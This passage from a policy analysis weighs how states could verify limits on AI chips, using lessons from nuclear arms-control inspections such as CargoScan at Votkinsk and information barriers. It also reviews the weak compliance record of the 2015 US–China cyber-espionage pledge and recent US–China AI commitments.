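ScienceBlogs reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the missile-counting scheme, apparently because of its cost. Some of the history is uncertain. Simmons wrote about it roughly 20 years later, and one reader of the blog suspected the missile was really the MX, a newer model, though the mathematics is the same for either missile.

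### What the hidden channel means for chip reports

A chip's attestation is also a signed message from a device that a rival may have designed. If the chipmaker secretly kept a copy of each chip's private identity key, it could read messages hidden in the chip's signatures. An official in Beijing could read every report from an Nvidia chip, see only approved firmware versions, and unknowingly forward stolen information to the United States.

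Suppose each signature hid 256 bits, or 32 bytes, of secret data. If 100,000 chips each sent one signed report a day, they could leak 3.2 megabytes daily, and stealing a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 850 years. But 256 bits is a common length for an encryption key, so a single report could leak the key that protected the model. Limiting reports to "pass" or "fail" would not prevent this, because the secret would be in the signature.

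The states could choose a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, so a device can't secretly choose among several. They could also reduce the number of signatures that leave the building. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads. It checks that data came from authentic equipment, adds its own signature and gives the data to the host, which can review it and remove sensitive parts before forwarding it. In a data center, a similar box could check the chips' signatures, discard them and put one signature on a summary. The two states would then have to examine one box closely instead of trusting 100,000 signatures.

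Attestation requests also create a risk for the host. Each request includes a nonce, a random-looking number, which the inspecting state could choose in order to trigger a hidden kill switch in the chip. The host could add a random number of its own and give the chip only a hash of the two. Neither state could then choose the number that reached the chip, and the inspecting state could still confirm that the answer was new.

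### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty put American equipment at a working Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and the two looked similar enough that a banned stage could leave the plant inside a legal-looking container. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how up to 30 inspectors lived beside such a plant and watched its fence and exits without going inside. They checked most departing objects by looking at, measuring or weighing them, and used X-rays only when necessary.

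The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, took longer to introduce. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet workers laid the foundation for its building and built a shielding wall. Most of the equipment was in place by mid-November 1989. The two governments signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures in December, and the X-ray source was installed in January 1990.

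In March 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready to use, and a missile left the Soviet plant at Votkinsk without the scan the Americans wanted. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The two sides settled the dispute, and monitoring at Votkinsk and at the American plant in Magna, Utah, then worked largely as the negotiators had intended.

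An X-ray that can identify a banned missile can also reveal details of a legal one, so the host had reason to care how inspectors used it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that American "overkill" in monitoring technology had sometimes slowed inspections, although officials thought the equipment might be needed for a later treaty on long-range missiles.

During the argument over CargoScan at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union could still send out its missile and accept the diplomatic consequences. With AI chips, however, a similar dispute could shut down the data center if the chips needed a license that depended on a jointly accepted monitoring device. Negotiators would have to decide in advance who could declare a device ready and what the chips would do while it was out of service.

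### Displays that show only yes or no

Checking a nuclear warhead is harder than checking a missile stage, because a full radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. Specialists therefore developed information barriers, which take the sensitive measurement inside a closed system and show the inspector only the conclusion, usually with a green or red light.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on equipment that would let IAEA inspectors monitor plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons worked. The devices would check a few attributes, such as whether an object contained weapons-grade plutonium and whether there was more than an agreed amount. American specialists demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in 2000, and a Russian weapons laboratory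 demonstrated another in 2009, after the initiative had ended. Neither country ever placed any material under the proposed system.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They designed an information barrier together and tested inspection procedures in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector. They used radioactive cobalt in place of weapons material. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons could help design the equipment, but it did not fully solve how to authenticate a device that had been in the host's possession.

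The barrier makes authentication harder because it hides the raw data that inspectors would normally check for signs of a fault or a trick. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser said that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Inspectors could test the machine with known objects, but a hidden switch might make it work properly during the test and give false results afterward.

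*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost 30 years of research had not produced a viable and widely accepted system. Engineers had built several prototypes, but it was difficult to show that these prototypes contained no hidden switches or secret ways to send out data.

Kütt and Glaser built a detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade machines. The chip is so old that its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a nuclear inspection decades later. Inspectors can also realistically examine all of its roughly 3,500 transistors, whereas an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. An earlier design, described in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2016), also used as few components as possible, but it was meant to give researchers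 a cheap way to compare approaches and was not ready for real inspections.

The 2016 design compares an object's radiation with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides trust. The template serves the same purpose as the list of approved firmware hashes in a chip attestation, and in both cases the hard part is deciding what to trust as the reference. For example, a false warhead would match a template made from another false warhead.

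A processor as old as the 6502 could record readings from a power meter in a data center. It runs at about a million steps a second, so it could not inspect traffic on links that carry about a terabyte a second, as some of Huawei's do. Network taps would need much faster chips, which are harder to examine.

### Choosing a copy at random

MacArthur and colleagues offer a way around the dispute over who handles the device last:

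1. The two states design the device together, so that both know how it should work.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspecting state chooses one copy at random to use and at least one other to take home. The remaining copies stay under a joint seal as spares.
4. The inspecting state examines the copy it took home in any way it likes, including taking it apart.
5. Both sides test the copy they will use and then carry out the inspection.

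The host has certified every copy of the equipment, so it can let the inspectors choose any of them. The inspecting state has no chance to alter the copy it uses, but it can learn about it by examining another.

Random selection makes cheating risky for the host. Suppose the host secretly alters *k* of *N* copies, and inspectors choose one to use and one to examine. The chance that they use an altered copy and examine an honest one is:

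(*k* / *N*) × (*N* − *k*) / (*N* − 1)

With ten copies, of which the inspectors examine one, the host does best by altering five, which gives it a 28% chance of success. If the inspectors examine three, the host's best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognize any alteration in a copy they examined and that the host cannot change the chosen copy afterward, so somebody has to guard or seal every copy throughout. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

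Secret keys complicate the method. MacArthur and colleagues recommend devices with no secret keys and no "black boxes" from either side, but a device that signs reports needs a private key. If every copy had the same key, inspectors could extract it from the copy they took home and use it to forge reports. Giving each copy a different key at the factory would prevent this, but the copies would no longer be identical. One solution would be for each device to create its own key after the inspectors had chosen it, while both states watched and recorded the public half. This would be easier with a separate monitoring device than with current AI chips, which receive an identity secret at the factory.

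Programmable equipment is also harder to check than a simple sensor. As with Huawei's code, matching a device's software to a trusted copy does not show that the trusted copy is safe. Brotz notes that many of the tools for checking this are still being researched or do not exist, and recommends that one organization plant changes in a design while another tries to find them, much as the Bochum researchers did with altered chip layouts.

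### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Baker reviews the record of nuclear inspections and is fairly optimistic about AI. For each of the three main types of nuclear treaty, the strongest inspection system has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though a successful violation might still be secret. Weaker systems did fail. When inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, Iraq came close to building a weapon despite their visits.

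Baker concludes that states could reduce most of the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips to a level that nuclear inspectors managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which suggests that states could also share the locations of their data centers. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost no more than the inspections countries already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. These conclusions depend on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing private data.

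Baker's 2023 analysis focused on building mechanisms into the chips, an approach that makes the hardware problem particularly difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and other researchers, describes separate monitoring devices that are much closer to the equipment arms inspectors have used.

Tracking AI chips would be a much larger task than inspecting missiles under the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* records that each side carried out 60 short-notice inspections in the treaty's first three years. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, and 30 inspectors could not follow each one as it moved between buildings. Devices installed once per site would be more manageable, since the world has only hundreds or low thousands of large data centers.

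Nuclear inspectors also have easier things to measure, because plutonium and uranium are rare and radioactive, and missiles are large. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behavior before it happens. This objection is strongest against an agreement to ban dangerous models. It matters less if the two states only want to count chips or measure electricity, though they would then have to agree that those quantities indicate the danger well enough.

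The treaty devices also gave a rival much less power than an enforcement key would. A false seismometer reading could cause a crisis, but nobody could use a seismometer to switch off a missile. These cases therefore support verification-only keys and jointly built monitoring devices, but they offer very little evidence that a state would let a rival hold a key that could disable important machines, because neither superpower ever gave the other that kind of control over its weapons.

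Washington and Beijing would also start with less experience of inspecting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied mainly on satellites, then accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and later extended them to the long-range missiles that mattered more. Baker recommends a similar approach for AI, starting with a limited system whose rules allow it to expand quickly. Washington and Beijing could begin with one jointly designed power meter at a commercial data center in each country. Their engineers could then argue about seals, spare copies and repairs while little depended on the result.

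## What the 2015 cyber espionage agreement shows about bilateral commitments

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own industries. A shared-key agreement would also require each country to give up something it could do in secret. The nuclear treaties let inspectors put equipment on a rival's territory, but the 2015 agreement gave neither side a way to check on the other. It is therefore a good test of what a promise without verification can achieve between these two governments.

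### What Obama and Xi promised

The terms appear in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and the law firm Akin Gump reproduced the cybersecurity section in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Rennack and Theohary, in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for Congress, list four main commitments:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covered theft meant to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.
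- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity.
- Both would promote rules for how states should behave in cyberspace.
- Senior officials would hold regular talks on cybercrime.

Officials were to hold the talks twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. They would not check whether the hacking had stopped.

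The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which both countries wanted to continue. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people. The agreement did not prohibit another theft of that kind, because a spy agency would use such records to identify and recruit agents, not to help a company. It also set no penalty for violations.

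Even the central promise had two large gaps. A government could deny that it "knowingly" supported a group of hackers, and it could deny that it meant to help its companies. For example, the agreement allowed Chinese hackers to steal the design of an American jet engine for the air force but not for a state-owned company's airliner, though the same company sometimes builds both military and civilian aircraft.

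### The threat that came first

Washington had been increasing the pressure for more than a year. In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, for hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from what they stole. On August 30, less than a month before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use this power against Chinese companies.

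Xi responded quickly by sending a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington in early September for several days of talks. On September 16, Obama described the alleged theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service. The two presidents announced their agreement nine days later, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

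Beijing could make the promise without admitting anything, because Xi had always denied that China stole commercial secrets. Washington gave up little by agreeing, because it maintained that it did not spy on behalf of its companies. At his joint news conference with Xi, Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words, and he kept the option of sanctions open (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

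### FireEye's count

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American cybersecurity company that investigated break-ins for its clients. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye counted by month the networks that 72 suspected China-based groups had penetrated. According to SecurityWeek, it found 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, including 182 at organizations in the United States.

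The number of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Because these are monthly counts of active intrusions, a break-in that lasted half a year would count in each of six months. The drop therefore reflects hackers losing or giving up existing access as well as fewer new attacks.

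News reports at the time were generally positive about this. Reuters, citing security executives and government advisers, reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) that the Chinese government "appears to be abiding" by its pledge. But FireEye analyst Will Glass told FCW that the company was not saying China was "packing up and going home". Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 China-based groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

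FireEye's count is also limited by its sample. The 262 intrusions were into organizations that had hired the company, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a blog's copy of a news report. The count would miss companies that didn't know they had been hacked or that had hired a competitor. One competitor, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that it had blocked attempts by hackers linked to the Chinese government to break into seven American technology and drug companies. The first attempt, it said, came the day after the agreement. Because CrowdStrike stopped the attacks, nobody could tell what the hackers would have taken or who would have received it.

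FireEye's counts for the latest months were probably too low as well. Investigators often discover a break-in long after it begins. Mandiant, FireEye's investigations business, found a median delay of 146 days in 2015. If that still held, about half of the intrusions that began in January 2016 would still have been undiscovered when FireEye published its report in June. This delay might have made a true count of ten look like five, but it can't explain a fall from 70.

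### The evidence from 2018

American officials became much more critical over the next two years, but their accounts differed. In February 2018, the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that Chinese hacking continued, though at much lower volumes than before the agreement. Most of the detected operations against private industry targeted defense contractors or technology and communications firms. Stealing from a defense contractor might well count as ordinary espionage, which the agreement allowed.

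In March, the US Trade Representative published the results of an investigation into China's technology policies. It concluded that China was still hacking American firms for trade secrets and other sensitive commercial information, as it had for more than a decade. In November, an update found that the hacking had not stopped. The two assessments are compatible, since hackers can steal valuable secrets in a few break-ins. But much of the Trade Representative's detailed evidence, including the case against the five PLA officers, was from before 2015, and the investigation was meant to decide whether to impose tariffs on China.

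The Justice Department made more specific allegations on December 20, 2018, when it charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors said the men belonged to a hacking group known as APT10 and worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. From about 2006, the group allegedly stole data from more than 45 American companies and government agencies. From about 2014, it allegedly also broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies, and used that access to reach the providers' clients in at least 12 countries. Prosecutors said the conspiracy continued into 2018. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said China had broken its 2015 commitment, and Britain and other American allies made similar accusations.

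The indictment is better evidence of a violation than the Trade Representative's report because it describes a state-linked campaign that continued well after the promise. It is still incomplete evidence because China denied the charges, neither man has stood trial in the United States, and the indictment named no Chinese company that had received the stolen secrets. Another case, made public by prosecutors in Pittsburgh in November 2017, shows why "knowingly" is hard to prove. The prosecutors accused three employees of a Chinese security company of hacking several firms, and one of the three of stealing commercial data on satellite navigation from the American company Trimble in 2015 and 2016. Researchers had linked the security company to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

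### Why the intrusions fell

According to SecurityWeek, FireEye saw the decline in Chinese hacking begin in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. That was soon after the United States indicted the PLA officers, and American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had cut back its economic espionage in response to the charges. Reuters reported that the sharpest fall came in the summer of 2015, before the agreement, when Beijing had reason to fear sanctions. The pressure that led China to make the agreement may therefore have reduced the hacking more than the agreement itself did.

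Xi was also reorganizing the military. Chinese hacking units had operated quite freely, and some of their members may have been stealing secrets for companies on the side. Xi's anticorruption campaign made such side work riskier, and at the end of 2015 the PLA merged its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. Xi might have wanted tighter control over these units whatever Washington did. The new force came too late to cause the decline in hacking that began in 2014, but preparations for the reform and officers' fear of investigation could have had an earlier effect. The reorganization may also have left more commercial spying to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally harder to catch.

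Another possibility is that the hackers just got better at hiding. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that many observers thought so. PLA hackers had made themselves easy to identify, for example by logging in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking infrastructure. Greg Austin, a scholar of Chinese cyber policy, thought China had also moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. The earlier approach collected pricing information along with technical designs, which may have made some military spying look commercial. APT10's alleged use of service providers fits the concealment explanation well, because a hacker who enters through a company's IT contractor can look like a technician doing routine work. One such break-in can also expose dozens of clients.

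A simple calculation helps show how much concealment would have to explain:

detected intrusions = actual intrusions × share detected

If actual intrusions had stayed the same while FireEye's figure fell from 70 to 5, the share it detected would have had to fall to a fourteenth of its earlier level, for example from 70% to 5%. If actual intrusions had halved, the share would have had to fall only to a seventh. A fourteenfold drop in detection seems unlikely in two years, especially since American intelligence agencies, which have sources FireEye lacks, also thought the volume had dropped. Some hackers had turned to other countries, since FireEye saw activity shift toward Taiwan, India and Japan.

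Most plausibly, American pressure and Xi's reforms together ended a lot of careless military hacking, while more skillful hackers continued or took over. The agreement may have helped by giving Xi a reason to discipline the military, or by making the lull last longer. Nobody can measure that contribution, because outsiders did not know what share of intrusions they were detecting. A treaty with inspections would have had the same problem to some extent, since inspectors cannot monitor every computer that could be used for hacking. The 2015 agreement was even harder to verify because it prohibited hacking only for certain motives, which are harder to observe than the hacking itself.

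The officials who were supposed to keep the agreement working also stopped meeting. They held three rounds of talks between December 2015 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced these with a new dialogue. The two countries repeated the 2015 promises at its first meeting in October 2017, but the dialogue lapsed as they moved toward a trade war. Worsening relations may have removed the remaining reasons for restraint without being the original cause of the agreement's failure, since the alleged APT10 campaign was under way long before the first tariffs.

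### Promises about nuclear weapons and AI

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, the official summaries they publish after a meeting. The statement was useful because the two countries had not made it jointly before, but it was also easy to make. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, and it is hard to see why any leader would want to give that decision to a machine. The statement provided no way to check compliance, and an inspector would need access to some of the most secret computer systems in either country.

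When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump went further on AI, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The official accounts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November", while China says "in November". Neither account mentions monitoring, chips or limits on what either country may build.

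The first exchange took place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the dialogue in trade talks gives it an existing forum and the attention of senior officials, but the two governments could also use AI safety as a bargaining chip, or suspend work on it, in a dispute about tariffs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

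*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

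An incident channel is easier to check than a promise about hacking in at least one respect, because a government knows immediately when its call goes unanswered. In February 2023, for example, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It is much harder to know whether a government has failed to report an incident.

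The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and this time the accounts differed. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement or any military use of AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but includes no reply from Trump.

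The two versions would require different things. Bessent's covers only military decisions, and a human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets that a machine had chosen. Xi's covers all AI and describes human control as a goal, but does not say that the two countries have agreed to anything. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. If one country later let a machine choose targets, the two governments would have no agreed wording for deciding whether that was a violation.

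| Commitment | Do both governments' published accounts contain it? | How either side could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: no hacking for commercial advantage | Yes | Its own intelligence and the findings of private security firms |
| 2024: human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes | No agreed method |
| September 2026: AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes, with small differences | By seeing whether the other side attends and answers, though not whether it reports every incident |
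| November 2026: humans involved in military AI decisions | No | No agreed method |

Relations also came under strain again almost immediately. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the coming tests of the relationship.

### What jointly held keys would add

The 2015 agreement is an encouraging sign that Beijing can move quickly. It was announced less than four weeks after the first report of sanctions. The threat was specific, Xi's visit set a natural deadline, and Washington could withdraw the threat if Beijing agreed. Such pressure would be harder to apply to AI chips because the United States has already imposed many of its export controls. It could offer to lift some, but that would be a concession, and domestic opposition would make it politically difficult.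 Joint keys would also require both countries to accept something new, whereas in 2015 each could say it was only promising to continue behaving as before.

Keys could add evidence that doesn't depend on catching somebody. FireEye had no full list of break-ins to check its findings against, but the two states would have a register of governed chips. If 1,000 registered chips in Shanghai were due to send signed reports on Monday and only 940 did, American officials would know which 60 had not reported. They would not know why, since the chips might be broken, but they could ask about those particular chips and expect an answer. The two states could also base the agreed rule on something a chip can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run, so that nobody would need to establish motives.

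Jointly held keys might also hold up better than a promise during a dispute. Chips that accepted only firmware signed by both states would go on rejecting other firmware through a trade war, even if the officials responsible had stopped speaking. But a scheme in which both states had to approve new licenses every three months would have needed their cooperation throughout 2018, when the cyber dialogue had lapsed.

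The keys would not control ungoverned chips or determine what happens after a violation. In 2018 the United States publicly accused China, with the support of its allies, and China denied everything. A signed report would be harder to deny than an indictment, but either government could still claim that the other had forged it or that the chip was faulty. The signature also could not make a government willing to act on the report when doing so would harm its own interests.

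Joint holding would also create an attractive target for the kind of hackers the 2015 agreement was about. APT10 allegedly targeted service providers because breaking into one could give it access to many other companies, and a center that signs firmware for millions of chips would be a far more valuable target. The 2015 agreement would not forbid a state from stealing a governance key to control its rival's computers, because it covers only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. The two governments could agree to ban key theft separately, but compliance would be about as hard to verify as it was under the 2015 agreement. Requiring both states' signatures would stop an outsider who had stolen only one key, but it would offer much less protection against either state, which would already hold one key and need to steal only the other.
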